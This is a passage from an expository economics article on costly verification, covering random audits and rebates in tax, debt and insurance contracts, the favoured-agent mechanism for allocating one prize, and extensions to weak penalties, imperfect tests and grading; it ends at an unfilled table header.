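Standard debt is one such curve. It rises with the borrower's wealth up to the face value and is flat above it. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that this is the only shape for which an efficient scheme has no random audits. A borrower whose wealth barely covers the debt keeps almost nothing by being honest, so the threat of losing everything does little to deter a lie. If the debt is 60, a borrower with 61 keeps 1 by reporting honestly, but keeps 41 by reporting 20 and escaping an audit. The lender therefore has to audit about 98% of reports of 20. Auditing half was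 enough in the first example only because no one had wealth just above 60.

### Agents who dislike risk

The rebate in the three-level example is a large gamble for an honest agent with 60, who keeps everything after an audit and only 7.6 without one. Risk-neutral agents don't mind, but most taxpayers and policyholders would. Mookherjee and Png (1989) studied risk-averse agents in a model that covers both taxes and insurance. According to *Disputes, debt, and equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2019), Mookherjee and Png also found that the principal should audit at random and reward agents whose audits confirm their reports.

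The argument for random audits is the same as Townsend's. If having nothing is bad enough for the agent, a good scheme always leaves an honest agent with something. Auditing with certainty would then deter lying more than necessary, so the principal can audit less often.

Rewarding honest agents when they are audited adds to their risk, but if the reward is small enough, the gain in deterrence outweighs the harm from that risk. Suppose a scheme treats honest low-income agents alike whether or not they are audited. It can then be changed to take a little from those who aren't audited and give it to those who are, keeping the average the same. The harm from bearing a small gamble is roughly proportional to the square of the stake, so halving the stake cuts the harm to a quarter. But the deterrent effect only halves, because a liar who escapes an audit pays the extra charge in full.

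For example, suppose that *c* in money is worth √*c* to an agent, and that agents have either 36 or 100. Agents who report 36 pay nothing. Honest rich agents pay 36 and keep 64, which is worth 8 to them. A rich agent who lies keeps 100, worth 10, if not audited, and nothing if audited. The principal therefore has to audit 20% of the low reports to deter lying.

If the principal instead charges 0.7 for an unaudited low report and pays 2.9 when an audit confirms the report, honest agents with 36 are as well off as before, and the required audit rate falls to 19.7%. If an audit costs 10, the principal saves 0.028 per low report on audits and spends 0.014 more on payments, so the net saving is less than 1% of the audit bill. Risk aversion can make the best reward very small.

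Mookherjee and Png also asked whether audit rates should still fall as income rises. If an exposed liar ends up with nothing, and having nothing is worth zero, the rate needed to deter a given liar is

*a* = 1 − (value of honesty) / (value of an unaudited lie).

If two reports tempt the same agents, the one with the lower unaudited payment must be audited more often, because agents gain more by making it falsely. Audit rates therefore fall as reported income rises, as long as unaudited payments rise with income. A wage subsidy that grows with the first few thousand dollars of earnings breaks this pattern, because reporting somewhat higher earnings brings a larger subsidy. In the example above, a report that paid the agent 5 without an audit would require an audit rate of 22% instead of 20%.

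### Insurance claims

*Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* (Fagart and Picard, 1999) derives the best insurance policy when the insurer audits claims at random. If policyholders' dislike of a given gamble does not depend on their wealth, the best policy pays nothing for losses below a threshold. Above the threshold, a policyholder whose claim passes an audit bears a fixed deductible, and the insurer pays the rest. If the claim is not audited, the policyholder bears an additional deductible, which shrinks towards zero as the loss grows.

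Suppose a loss of 1,000 carries an ordinary deductible of 200 and an additional one of 100. The insurer then pays 800 after an audit and 700 without one. It rewards honesty by waiving the additional deductible, which customers might find easier to accept than a cash prize.

The simple threshold and deductible depend on a special assumption about attitudes to risk. Economists usually consider it more realistic to assume that people become more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer. Fagart and Picard found that, in that case, the insurer may do best to pay something even for small claims, and its payments may not always rise with the loss.

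An insurer can also do better by basing audits on signs of fraud, as Picard (2025) notes in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, instead of treating all claims of the same size alike. Suppose that deterrence requires auditing half of all false claims, and that a warning sign appears in 60% of false claims and 10% of honest ones. If the insurer audits five sixths of the claims with the sign and no others, it checks half of the false claims but only about 8% of the honest ones. Without the sign, it would have to audit half of the honest claims too. This works only if people who make false claims cannot learn to avoid the sign.

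### Is it fair to reward only some honest people?

Border doubted that rebates would become part of tax law. He told Caltech it might not be fair for the government to "throw the dice" and reward some honest taxpayers while equally honest ones got nothing. He also thought American lawmakers would be reluctant to reward people for doing what good citizens should do anyway. Even a willing Congress would struggle to pass such a system, because only certain income groups would qualify, and which ones would depend on how incomes were distributed. The Los Angeles Times' *Reward for Truth on a 1040 Could Pay, Study Finds* (1986) reported a similar doubt about how Congress would view the idea.

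A defender of rebates could reply that everyone who makes the same report has the same chance of a reward. But someone who has paid 52.4 would find that equality hard to appreciate on learning that a neighbour with the same income paid nothing.

A better defence is that audits are a burden. Wilde described the random audits that the IRS then carried out every two or three years as line-by-line checks in which taxpayers had to produce marriage and birth certificates. Compensating people for time and trouble that other taxpayers were spared could justify a modest rebate, but probably not the return of their entire tax.

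The principal can also give up rebates, but must then audit more. In the three-level example, a flat charge of 44 raises the audit rate for the middle group from 16% to about 29%. If an audit costs 10, this adds about 1.26 in audit costs per honest agent in that group, or 3% of what the agent pays. A government could reasonably pay that much to treat equally honest people equally. The added cost may be even smaller if agents are risk-averse.

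None of this is an argument against random audits themselves, since the principal in the first example halved its audit bill without paying any rebates. Random audits give some honest people more trouble than others, but tax offices already accept this. The more practical obstacle was that Congress, not the IRS, set the taxes and the fines.

### Why loans still look like debt

Random audits also make it harder to explain why debt is so common. In the earlier example, the borrower's income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the lender needs 36 on average after paying 10 for each audit. Standard debt left the borrower 8 on average, while a profit share with audits every time left only 4.

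With random audits and refunds that follow Kattwinkel and Preusser's formulas, a share of about 83% of the profit is enough. The audit rate is about 83% for a report of zero and falls to zero for a report of 100. The lender audits 54% of the time, compared with 60% under debt, and the borrower keeps about 8.6, more than under debt. Both contracts are efficient in Border and Sobel's sense, because neither collects more than the other from every type. The share contract takes less than debt from borrowers who earned under about 72 and more from the rest.

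However, this contract would be very risky. An honest borrower who earned 50 would keep about 13 if audited and nothing otherwise. Risk aversion would rule out such a large gamble, but debt still would not be the best contract. As Duncan and Nolan explain, if audits are accurate, the best contract for a risk-averse borrower still combines random audits with payments that vary with income even in fairly good years. Such a contract is more like a share of the profit than a loan.

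They argue that debt contracts become optimal again when audits make mistakes. Suppose a lie would gain the borrower 40, and audits catch every liar but wrongly flag one in twenty of the honest reports they check. The lender could audit 10% of low reports and charge a penalty of 400, or audit all of them and charge 40. Either plan deters the lie and costs an honest borrower with a low income an average of 2 in wrongful penalties. But that borrower has a 0.5% chance of losing 400 under the first plan and a 5% chance of losing 40 under the second. A risk-averse borrower prefers the second plan, and if audits are cheap enough, the extra audits are worth their cost.

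Smaller penalties also make it harder to deter the biggest lies. An audit rate that stops a borrower with a middling income from reporting a low one may not stop a borrower with a high income, who has more to gain. Duncan and Nolan show that when audits are imperfect and cheap enough, the best contract calls for auditing the lowest reports with certainty and leaves the borrower to bear the risk in better years, much like standard debt. If audits are expensive, random audits may still be best.

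In their numerical work, whether the contract is debt or something closer to equity depends mainly on how accurate audits are. The resulting debt contracts also match the broad relationships between interest rates, default rates and borrowing among American firms. This match is encouraging but indirect evidence, because it does not measure how often real auditors or bankruptcy courts wrongly contradict an honest borrower.

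Another explanation is that lenders cannot commit to a lottery. Duncan and Nolan cite a 2000 model by Krasa and Villamil in which a lender audits only if it expects the penalties to exceed the cost. If it expects this for a given report, it will audit every such report instead of choosing at random. Rewards for honest reports may disappear as well. The thesis *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?* (1998) found that when an insurer cannot commit to its audits, the best contract pays a policyholder the same with or without an audit.

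## Giving one prize to one of several applicants without payments

Lenders, insurers and tax offices can deter lies by adjusting what people pay. In the 2014 model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, the principal can only decide which of several applicants gets a prize that applicants of every type want.

How much an applicant wants the prize doesn't affect what they report. Applicants make no payments and can lose only the prize, so each makes whichever report gives them the best chance of winning.

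### The principal's problem

An applicant's type *t* is the value to the principal of giving them the prize. The principal knows how likely each type is but not which type each applicant has, and applicants' types are independent. An audit reveals an applicant's type without error. It costs the principal *c*, which may differ between applicants, and costs the applicant nothing.

Averaged over the other applicants' honest reports, the two probabilities that the principal has to choose for each applicant are *P*(*t*), the chance that someone who reports *t* wins, and *Q*(*t*), the chance that they win after passing an audit. The principal maximises the sum, over all applicants, of the average of

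*P*(*t*) × *t* − *Q*(*t*) × *c*,

which is the value of the winner minus the cost of audits. The incentive constraint is that for every true type *t* and every false report *t′*,

*P*(*t*) ≥ *P*(*t′*) − *Q*(*t′*).

The left side is an honest applicant's chance of winning, and the right side is a liar's chance, since a liar wins only if there is no audit.

The right side doesn't depend on the liar's true type, whereas in the tax models a rich agent and a poor one gained different amounts from the same false report. Here a given lie succeeds equally often for everyone, so the applicant most tempted to lie is the one least likely to win when honest. If *m* is that applicant's chance of winning when honest, the principal has to audit just enough that no false report wins more often than *m*, so *Q*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *m*.

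With this substitution, each applicant contributes the average of *P*(*t*) × (*t* − *c*), plus *m* × *c*. A higher *m* reduces the auditing needed for every report the applicant might make, because lying becomes less attractive. But the principal must then sometimes give that applicant the prize even when their project is poor.

### Building the rule

Suppose a funder has two applicants, A and B. Each project is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and an audit costs 0.08. Without audits, the funder has to choose blindly and gets 0.5 on average. If it could see both values for free, it would average two thirds.

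An obvious way to use audits is to check the highest report every time and give that applicant the prize if the report is true. No applicant can win by lying, so the better project always wins. The funder gets about 0.667 − 0.08, or 0.587.

Ben-Porath and colleagues improve on this in stages. When the highest report is below 0.08, an audit costs more than the project is worth, so the funder would do better to skip the audit and award no prize. Giving the prize to one of the two applicants at random would be better still, since even a poor project is worth something. Both reports are this low less than 1% of the time, so the two changes together add less than 0.001.

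The funder gains more by always giving A the prize when both reports are below 0.08. Then A wins whenever B's report is below 0.08, whatever A reports, so A has no reason to lie and the funder can skip the audit even if A reports 0.9. This avoids an audit about 7% of the time and raises the funder's average to 0.593.

The result is a *favoured-agent mechanism*, which has a favoured applicant and a threshold for *net value*, an applicant's type minus the cost of auditing them. If every other applicant reports a net value below the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the prize and the funder audits no one. Otherwise, the funder audits the applicant with the highest reported net value, who may be the favoured applicant, and gives them the prize if their report is true.

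So far the threshold is zero, which is too low. If B reports *x* and the funder ignores the claim, it funds A's project, which is worth 0.5 on average. If the funder instead audits the higher of the two reports, it pays 0.08 and gets the better project. B's project is better with probability *x*, and then by *x*/2 on average, so the funder's choice improves by *x*²/2 on average. This gain exceeds 0.08 only if *x* is above 0.4, so the funder should ignore lower claims from B. Net of the audit cost, the threshold is 0.32.

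| Rule | How often the funder audits | Average value of the winner | Value minus audit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never audit | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always audit the highest report | 100% | 0.667 | 0.587 |
| Favour A, threshold 0 | 92% | 0.667 | 0.593 |
| Favour A, threshold 0.32 | 60% | 0.656 | 0.608 |

With the higher threshold, the funder sometimes gives the prize to a worse project, but it spends 40% less on audits than if it always checked the highest report. A wins 58% of the time. In 40% of cases A wins because B's report is too low, and in another 18% A beats B after B makes a strong claim.

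Better applicants raise the funder's average payoff, though a stronger rival can lower the payoff in a particular case. If A's project is worth 0.9 and B's is worth 0.3, A wins without an audit. If B's is worth 0.5, A still wins, but only after an audit that costs 0.08.

### The three theorems

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no more complicated mechanism can do better, which these steps alone don't establish. They show in Theorem 1 that a mechanism is optimal if and only if it is essentially a randomisation over optimal favoured-agent mechanisms. "Essentially" means that they ignore probability-zero events and treat two mechanisms as the same if they have the same *P* and *Q*. The principal therefore only has to choose a favoured agent and a threshold.

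Theorem 2 gives the number. For a given favoured applicant, the best threshold is *t*\* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of auditing that applicant. The cutoff *t*\* depends on the applicant's distribution function *F*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that their type is at most *x*. It is the point at which

∫ *F*(*x*) d*x* = *c*,

with the integral running from the lowest possible type up to *t*\*.

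This integral is the average amount by which the favoured applicant's type falls short of *t*\*, counting the shortfall as zero when the type is higher. It is therefore the principal's average gain from being able to replace the favoured applicant with someone worth *t*\* whenever that is an improvement. At the cutoff, this gain equals the cost of the audit. In the example, *F*(*x*) = *x*, so the integral is *t*\*²/2. Setting that equal to 0.08 gives *t*\* = 0.4 again.

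The proof compares this threshold with any other. A higher threshold makes a difference only if the strongest rival's net value lies between the two. The principal would then award the prize without an audit, even though an audit would have been worth its cost. With a lower threshold, the principal would run audits that weren't worth their cost.

Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the cutoff resembles one in Weitzman's 1979 theory of search, where a searcher must inspect an option before taking it. Doval later studied a searcher who may take an option without inspecting it, and found the same cutoff as Ben-Porath and colleagues.

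By Theorem 3, the principal should favour the applicant with the highest *t*\* − *c*. This value is the threshold that another applicant must reach before the principal will consider anyone other than the favoured applicant, so a higher value means that the principal is more willing to give the favoured applicant the prize without an audit.

Neither formula depends on the number of applicants. If A faced four rivals like B instead of one, the threshold would still be 0.32, but all four would report less than 0.4 only 2.6% of the time, so the funder would audit almost every award and A would gain little from being favoured.

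### Why one favoured applicant is enough

The proof of Theorem 1 starts by fixing each applicant's lowest chance of winning, *m*. Given these chances, the principal does best with a *threshold mechanism*. If anyone's net value is above the threshold, the applicant with the highest net value wins. Applicants whose net value is below the threshold win with chance exactly *m*.

For a given threshold, the principal's payoff is linear in these guaranteed chances, so the principal does at least as well by giving one applicant the largest possible guarantee and the rest none as by spreading guarantees among several. In the example, A has a guarantee of 40% because B's report is below 0.4 with probability 40%. B has no guarantee and never wins without an audit.

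The difficult step is showing that threshold mechanisms are best for given guarantees. The original proof compares many small changes in who wins at different combinations of types. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a much shorter proof that works only with each applicant's average chances of winning and uses a 1991 theorem by Kim Border.

Border's theorem identifies which average chances of winning are possible. The probability that an applicant with a type above some level wins cannot exceed the probability that there is such an applicant. The theorem shows that if this condition holds for every choice of levels, and higher types never have lower chances, then some rule for awarding the prize produces those chances.

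With a finite number of types, a *greedy* procedure now solves the problem. The principal gives the highest net value as large a chance of winning as possible, then does the same for the next highest, and so on. An applicant worth 0.9 can win at most 90% of the time, because the rival is better in the other 10%, so the procedure gives that applicant a 90% chance. It continues downwards until the remaining probability is only just enough to meet the guarantees. In the example this happens at 0.4, the cutoff found earlier. Erlanson and Kleiner adapt the argument to a continuous range of types. Lipman's *An elementary proof of the optimality of threshold mechanisms* (2015) gives another proof of the same step.

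### Whom to favour

If two applicants are alike except that one is costlier to audit, the principal should favour the costlier one, because the principal audits the favoured applicant least. Suppose auditing A still costs 0.08 while auditing B costs 0.02. Then *t*\* − *c* is 0.32 for A and 0.18 for B. Favouring A brings the funder about 0.635 on average, and favouring B about 0.622.

If A is favoured, B has to report more than 0.34 to be considered. The funder then compares each project's value minus its audit cost. B with a project worth 0.60 beats A with one worth 0.65 because auditing B costs more than 0.05 less.

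Better applicants are also more likely to be favoured. If every possible value of A's project rose by 0.1, A's threshold would rise by 0.1 too. Applicants with less risky projects are also more likely to be favoured, because there is less to learn from auditing them. If A's project could only be worth between 0.25 and 0.75, with the same average as before, the threshold would rise from 0.32 to about 0.45.

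However, a small chance of a brilliant project doesn't change *t*\*, which doesn't depend on how values above it are distributed. If the favoured applicant has such a project, the principal gains as much from it by awarding the prize without an audit as by auditing first, so this possibility doesn't affect the choice between the two.

The favoured applicant may hardly ever win. In an example from the paper, A's project is worth 1 on average, but A is so costly to audit that no project could justify the expense. B costs almost nothing to audit and is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.99 to 1.99. The principal should favour A with a threshold of 1. B exceeds that threshold about 99% of the time and then always wins, because A's net value is below 1, so A wins only slightly more than 1% of the time. Ben-Porath and colleagues overstate the point when they add that A could still be very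 likely to have the better project. With an average of 1, A's chance of beating B cannot be much above one half.

Still, any applicant would rather be favoured, because the favoured applicant always wins with the highest net value and may also win without it. Other applicants can win only if they have the highest net value.

This gives applicants a reason to make themselves hard to audit, for example by keeping poor records. In the example with equal audit costs, B could raise their chance of winning from 42% to 58% by becoming slightly costlier to audit than A. Further increases would raise the standard that A has to meet, but they would also count against B when the funder compares net values. With uniform values these two effects cancel, so B's chance would stay at 58%. If high types are rarer than low ones, the first effect is larger, and the favoured applicant gains from becoming costlier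 still. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove this in their online appendix, although the article's main text mistakenly states the reverse. They suggest that a principal facing such behaviour may have to modify the rule.

### Honesty when applicants know their rivals' types

The mechanism is *ex post incentive compatible*, meaning that an applicant who knew every rival's type would still have no reason to lie, as long as the rivals were honest. This is stronger than the constraint requires. B can win only by reporting a net value above the threshold, and the funder audits every such report before awarding the prize, so B can't win by lying. If B's report is below the threshold, A wins without an audit, whatever A reports. If B's report is above it, A must also pass an audit to win.

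This makes the rule easier to use, because applicants don't have to guess how strong the field is and a leaked report does no harm. With one small change, they don't have to believe that the others are honest either. If an audit exposes a lie, the funder picks another applicant at random, audits them, and gives them the prize only if they told the truth. Honesty is then a *dominant strategy*, meaning that no applicant can do better by lying, whatever the others do.

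The best mechanism makes honesty optimal for each applicant whatever the rivals' types are. This is surprising, because ordinary incentive compatibility requires only that honesty be optimal on average over those types. Erlanson and Kleiner proved that the principal can't use this weaker requirement to save on audits. For every incentive compatible mechanism, there is an ex post incentive compatible one in which each type has the same average chance of winning and the same average chance of being audited.

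In one example, an applicant faces a rival from one of three equally likely groups, and the applicant's three possible reports win 80%, 20% and 40% of the time on average. To deter lying on average, the principal must ensure that no lie wins more than 20% of the time. Each report therefore wins without an audit 20% of the time, and the three reports win after an audit 60%, 0% and 20% of the time.

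However, the report that does worst on average is not the worst against every group of rivals. If honesty has to be best against each group separately, a lie can win no more often than the worst report against that group, which is only 10% on average. The principal would therefore have to raise all three audit probabilities by 10 percentage points. Erlanson and Kleiner avoid this by rearranging the chances of winning so that the same report is worst against every group, while each report's average stays the same. The audit probabilities then return to 60%, 0% and 20%.

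The equivalence fails when audits are inaccurate, when agents' preferences depend on one another's information, or when the decision is more general than awarding a single prize.

### Favouring one of several equals

In the first example, A and B are identical on paper, yet A wins 58% of the time. A's project wins even when it is worth 0.1 and B's is worth 0.35. Ben-Porath and colleagues recognise that this could look like bias. Towns that aren't favoured may put political pressure on a government choosing where to build a hospital, and a firm's divisions may waste effort protecting themselves from a head office that they think prefers another division. The principal may therefore want to treat everyone alike, even if doing so leaves it worse off.

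When the applicants are identical, the funder can treat them alike without lowering its payoff. By Theorem 1, it can toss a coin to decide whom to favour. Each applicant then wins half the time, and the funder still gets 0.608. Always auditing the highest report would also treat them alike, but it would lower the funder's payoff by about 0.021, or 3.5%. If the applicants differ, the coin toss lowers the funder's payoff, though the loss may be small. With audit costs of 0.08 and 0.02, the loss is about 1%.

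A coin toss answers the complaint that the funder has a favourite, but a worse project can still win. No rule can prevent that and also save on audits. If some report can win without an audit, even the weakest applicant could make that report falsely and sometimes win. To keep that applicant honest, the funder has to let them sometimes win when they tell the truth. A funder that never wants a worse project to win must therefore audit every winner. Here the funder would give up 0.021 by doing so, and could reasonably accept that loss if the prize matters a lot to the applicants.

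*Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) considers a queue of applicants who arrive over time. The best mechanism gives every applicant the same chances, and the principal still audits only the highest claim, when awarding the prize.

Ben-Porath and colleagues think that organisations already use something like their rule whenever they have a default choice. For example, a manager may have a unit in mind for a new project and consider another only if it claims special qualifications, which the manager then checks. They offer no data on how common this is, and they accept that the default may be the most experienced unit, regardless of the formula.

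### What the result depends on

The basic model assumes that the principal always prefers to give the prize to someone, but the result changes little if the principal values keeping it. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat the principal as one more applicant, with a known type and no audit cost. If the prize is worth more to the principal than the highest *t*\* − *c* among the applicants, the principal favours itself and gives the prize away only after an audit. Otherwise, it uses the same rule as before.

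Chen, Hu and Yang (2022) set out the case with a single applicant in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*. Suppose the value of the applicant's project is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and an audit costs 0.08. A principal who values the prize at 0.3 should give it away without an audit, even though the project may be worth less than 0.3. A principal who values the prize at 0.4 should keep it unless the applicant reports at least 0.48 and passes an audit.

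The assumption that audits are perfect matters more. An auditor who reads a random sample of an applicant's documents may get the wrong impression. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if such errors are small, a rule close to theirs is close to optimal. If audits reveal nothing, the principal can only give the prize to the applicant with the highest average value. Ben-Porath and colleagues do not solve the cases in between. Facts that no audit can check, such as an idea that a researcher has not written down, are easier to deal with. The principal cannot use applicants' reports about these facts, so it relies on the project's average value given what it can check.

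Independent types keep the incentive constraint simple. If two university departments competing for a post recruited from the same pool, a department with weak candidates would expect its rival's to be weak too, so its chance of getting away with a given lie would depend on its true type. The dean could also learn something about the favoured department from the rival's report, instead of judging it by its average.

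Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, study a related case in which the principal privately sees a signal correlated with a single agent's type, and find that the principal gains nothing from keeping the signal secret. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider it unrealistic to assume known and independent distributions, and show that a favoured-agent mechanism is still optimal for a principal who prepares for the worst case. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) reports that Ben-Porath and colleagues later showed that a principal with *m* prizes should have *m* favoured agents.

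Finally, the only penalty for lying is the loss of the prize, which is enough to deter lying because the audit comes before the award. Suppose that the funder could also impose a fine, that every applicant values the prize equally, and that the fine would lower an applicant's payoff by as much as the prize would raise it. A false claim then brings no gain on average if the funder audits half of the claims it would otherwise have checked. In the first example, this cuts the frequency of audits from 60% to about 36% and raises the funder's payoff from 0.608 to about 0.634. The best rule still has a favoured applicant, but the funder should set the threshold as if an audit cost 0.04.

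Audits may also burden honest applicants. If all applicants value the prize equally, and more than avoiding the burden, the best rule stays the same. But if applicants with better projects also want the prize more, they will accept more audits to get it. Their willingness to be audited then helps identify them, and a favoured-agent mechanism may no longer be best.

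## Adapting the rule to weak penalties, mistaken audits and repeated claims

A funder often learns the truth only after it has awarded the grant. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) mentions a vendor that tampered with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria. The American aid agency's inspectors listed the vendor as barred from future contracts, but only after it had made about $106,000 from the tampering.

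### Taking back part of the prize

In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, several applicants who look alike on paper compete for one prize. After awarding it, the principal learns the winner's true type for free. If the winner lied, the principal can destroy a share *r* of the prize's value to the winner. That share might be the unpaid part of a scholarship, or the chance that a court lets the funder recover its money.

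Let *P*(*t*) again be the chance that an applicant who reports *t* wins. A liar who reports *t′* wins with chance *P*(*t′*) but keeps only 1 − *r* of the prize, so honesty requires

*P*(*t*) ≥ (1 − *r*) × *P*(*t′*).

If the funder can take back 80%, the weakest applicant must win at least a fifth as often as the strongest.

Giving the prize to the highest report violates this condition. A weak applicant has almost no chance of winning with an honest report, so they claim the highest possible value and hope to keep a fifth of the prize. Middling and strong applicants then have to exaggerate too. In the only equilibrium, everyone reports the highest possible value, so the funder is in effect choosing at random.

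The funder can do better by limiting how much a high report helps. In the earlier example with two applicants, suppose audits are free and *r* is 80%. The best rule treats all reports below 0.37 alike and all reports above 0.84 alike. The higher report wins unless both fall in the same group, in which case the funder draws lots. Applicants in the top group win 92% of the time, five times as often as those in the bottom group, who win 18% of the time. The winning project is worth 0.658 on average, compared with 0.667 if liars lost everything and 0.5 in a lottery.

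Applicants above 0.84 differ little from one another, so drawing lots among them loses little. It also lowers the highest chance of winning, which lets the funder promise the weakest applicants a smaller chance. The funder could instead not draw lots among the best applicants and raise the lower threshold to 0.40, but the average would then be 0.656.

As the number of applicants grows, an honest weak applicant becomes less likely to win and more tempted to lie. With three applicants, the thresholds move to 0.66 and 0.70. With four or more, they meet at 0.69, and the best rule becomes a *shortlist*. The funder lists everyone above the threshold and some of those below it, then picks a winner from the list at random. If the list is empty, the funder draws from all the applicants. With many applicants, about a fifth of those below the threshold get onto the list. An applicant below the threshold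 who claimed to be above it would win five times as often but lose four fifths of the prize.

Under this rule the funder gets 0.691 on average whether there are four applicants or four hundred. With full penalties it would get 0.80 from four applicants and 0.91 from ten. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove the general result that adding applicants stops helping the funder beyond some number.

They also show that the funder can get the same result by discarding some applications at random and then choosing anyone above the bar. They compare this to stories on job forums about personnel departments that throw out every fifth application or a whole "unlucky" pile, though those departments may just want less to read.

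To set the bar, the funder has to know the distribution of types and how much of the prize it can take back. If it plans to recover 80% but recovers only 70%, an applicant below the bar gains by lying. The lie makes the applicant five times as likely to win, so even keeping only 30% of the prize is worth one and a half times as much, on average, as being honest. If everyone below the bar lies, the prize goes to a random applicant, and about 69% of winners are below the bar. But the funder would notice quickly, because it learns the truth about every winner.

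### When audits also cost money

Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, combines weak penalties with the audit costs of Ben-Porath and colleagues. If the principal audits a winner who reported *t′* with probability *q*(*t′*), honesty requires

*P*(*t*) ≥ *P*(*t′*) × (1 − *r* × *q*(*t′*)).

Only the product of *r* and *q* matters here, so a funder that can take back half as much has to audit twice as often. Weak penalties therefore act like a higher audit cost. An audit that costs 0.08 when the funder can take back 80% is equivalent to one that costs 0.10 with full penalties.

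The equivalence ends when *q* reaches one. A funder that already audits every winner with a top report cannot audit them more often, so it has to make top reports less likely to win. This is why Li's best rule only sometimes pools the top applicants. The table applies Li's formulas to projects worth anything from 0 to 1, with an audit cost of 0.08.

| Applicants | Best rule if the funder can take back 80% | Funder's average payoff | Payoff with full penalties |
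|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One threshold, at 0.45 | 0.596 | 0.608 |
| 3 | Two thresholds, at 0.69 and 0.77 | 0.636 | 0.676 |
| 4 | Shortlist with a bar at 0.74 | 0.638 | 0.722 |

With two applicants, the funder loses only 0.012 from weak penalties. To save on audits, it draws lots when both reports are below 0.45, so even the weakest applicant wins 22% of the time. This is more than a fifth of the strongest applicant's chance, so the funder doesn't need to change how it treats the highest reports. With four applicants, the weakest would rarely win under such a rule, and the loss from weak penalties rises to 0.084.

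Weak penalties also limit favouritism. Under full penalties, the funder can guarantee everything to A and nothing to B. If liars keep a fifth of the prize, a weak B with no honest chance of winning would lie, so each applicant needs a guarantee of at least 20%. In the two-applicant example, the guarantees total about 45%, so A can have at most about 25%.

In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, the principal favours applicants with less risky projects. Li finds that when a shortlist is best, the principal should instead favour the riskier group, because favoured applicants then also have better odds above the bar, and more of the riskier projects are very good. If one group is simply better than another and there are enough applicants, the principal should ignore the weaker group.

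Stronger penalties do not always reduce the pooling at the top. In Li's example with eight applicants and an audit cost of 0.4, auditing isn't worthwhile if the funder can take back only 80%, so the funder holds a lottery. As the penalty rises from there, the top pool first grows and then shrinks. A funder that gains new powers to recover money therefore has to recalculate the thresholds, which requires knowing both the audit cost and the distribution of types.

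### Scores that only hint at the truth

So far every audit has revealed the type exactly. An exam doesn't, since a weak student may have a good day. Pereyra and Silva (2020), in *Optimal object assignment mechanisms with imperfect type verification*, study a planner who assigns places of high and low quality, such as those at good and ordinary universities. The planner can test everyone for free and can refuse someone any place, but scores are only correlated with talent.

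With perfect tests, the planner could ask students how talented they are, give the good places to those who report the most talent, and refuse anyone who lied. With imperfect tests, the weakest student would claim to be the strongest, because they might get a score that fitted the claim. Pereyra and Silva show that the planner should let students choose between *tracks* before the exam. Each track has one cutoff for a good place and a lower one for an ordinary place. In the tracks meant for stronger students, the cutoff for a good place is lower and the cutoff for an ordinary place is higher, so a student is more likely to get a good place but also more likely to get no place.

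Suppose half of the students are strong and half are weak, with these chances of each score:

| Score | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 5% | 30% |
| 50 to 69 | 25% | 45% |
| 70 to 79 | 30% | 15% |
| 80 or more | 40% | 10% |

A cautious track gives students a good place if they score at least 80 and an ordinary place if they score between 50 and 80. A bold track gives them a good place if they score at least 70 and no place otherwise. If a good place is worth 2 and an ordinary place 1, strong students prefer the bold track, which is worth 1.40 to them on average, compared with 1.35 for the cautious track. Weak students prefer the cautious track, which is worth 0.80 to them on average, compared with 0.50 for the bold track.

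Out of 100 students, 35 strong and 5 weak ones then get good places. A single cutoff at about 73 would fill the same 40 places with 30 strong and 10 weak students. With perfect tests, all 40 would be strong, so in this example the tracks halve the number of places that go to weak students because of test errors. The cutoffs are only illustrative. Under the best rule, each type except the strongest is indifferent between its own track and the next one up.

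A drawback of the tracks is that a strong student who scores 71 gets a good place while a weak one who scores 78 gets an ordinary place. Also, 15 of the 50 strong students get nothing, even if ordinary places are left over. Pereyra and Silva accept this in exchange for better matching. If all places are equally good, the tracks serve no purpose and a single cutoff is best.

Hungary has a similar system, in which students choose between a normal and a high level before their final exams. The high level is harder to pass but can earn extra points worth 10% of the normal maximum. Students at the high level are more likely to get a programme they prefer, but also more likely to end up without a place.

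To set the cutoffs, the planner needs to know how scores vary at each level of talent. If the bold track is too generous, weak students will choose it. The planner would see this in the exam results, because students in the two tracks would have similar scores.

Ball and Kattwinkel consider a principal who can choose among several imperfect tests. For a given type, one test is more *discerning* than another if the principal can use it to achieve everything the other can. When each type has a most discerning test, the principal loses nothing by giving that test to everyone who reports that type.

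### Never punishing the honest

Pereyra and Silva's planner can leave an honest student with nothing after a bad exam. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) rules that out. In its example, students take an exam at home and report their own scores, and the teacher can call some of them in to repeat it. The students don't compete for places, and the teacher wants each grade to match the student's true score.

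They require that honesty be a dominant strategy and that an honest student never get less than their true score. The second requirement matters because some students will lie or make mistakes even when honesty is in their interest, and their classmates should not suffer for it. Penalties are also limited because no grade may fall below −*ξ*.

At first, they assume that the repeat exam always shows the true score. Their rule gives everyone at least a grade of *γ*. A student who reports *γ* or less gets *γ* and faces no audit. A student who reports a higher score *t* gets *t* unless an audit shows something else, in which case the grade is −*ξ*. The audit rate for a report of *t* is

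(*t* − *γ*) / (*t* + *ξ*).

This is again the gain from a lie divided by the loss if an audit exposes it. It makes every exaggerated report above *γ* worth *γ* on average, which any student can get by telling the truth.

Meir and colleagues prove that for any other rule that meets their requirements, some value of *γ* gives no more audits and no more overgrading. The teacher therefore only has to choose *γ*. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the choices look like this:

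| Guaranteed grade *γ* | Average overgrading | Students audited if liars get 0 | Students audited if liars get −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
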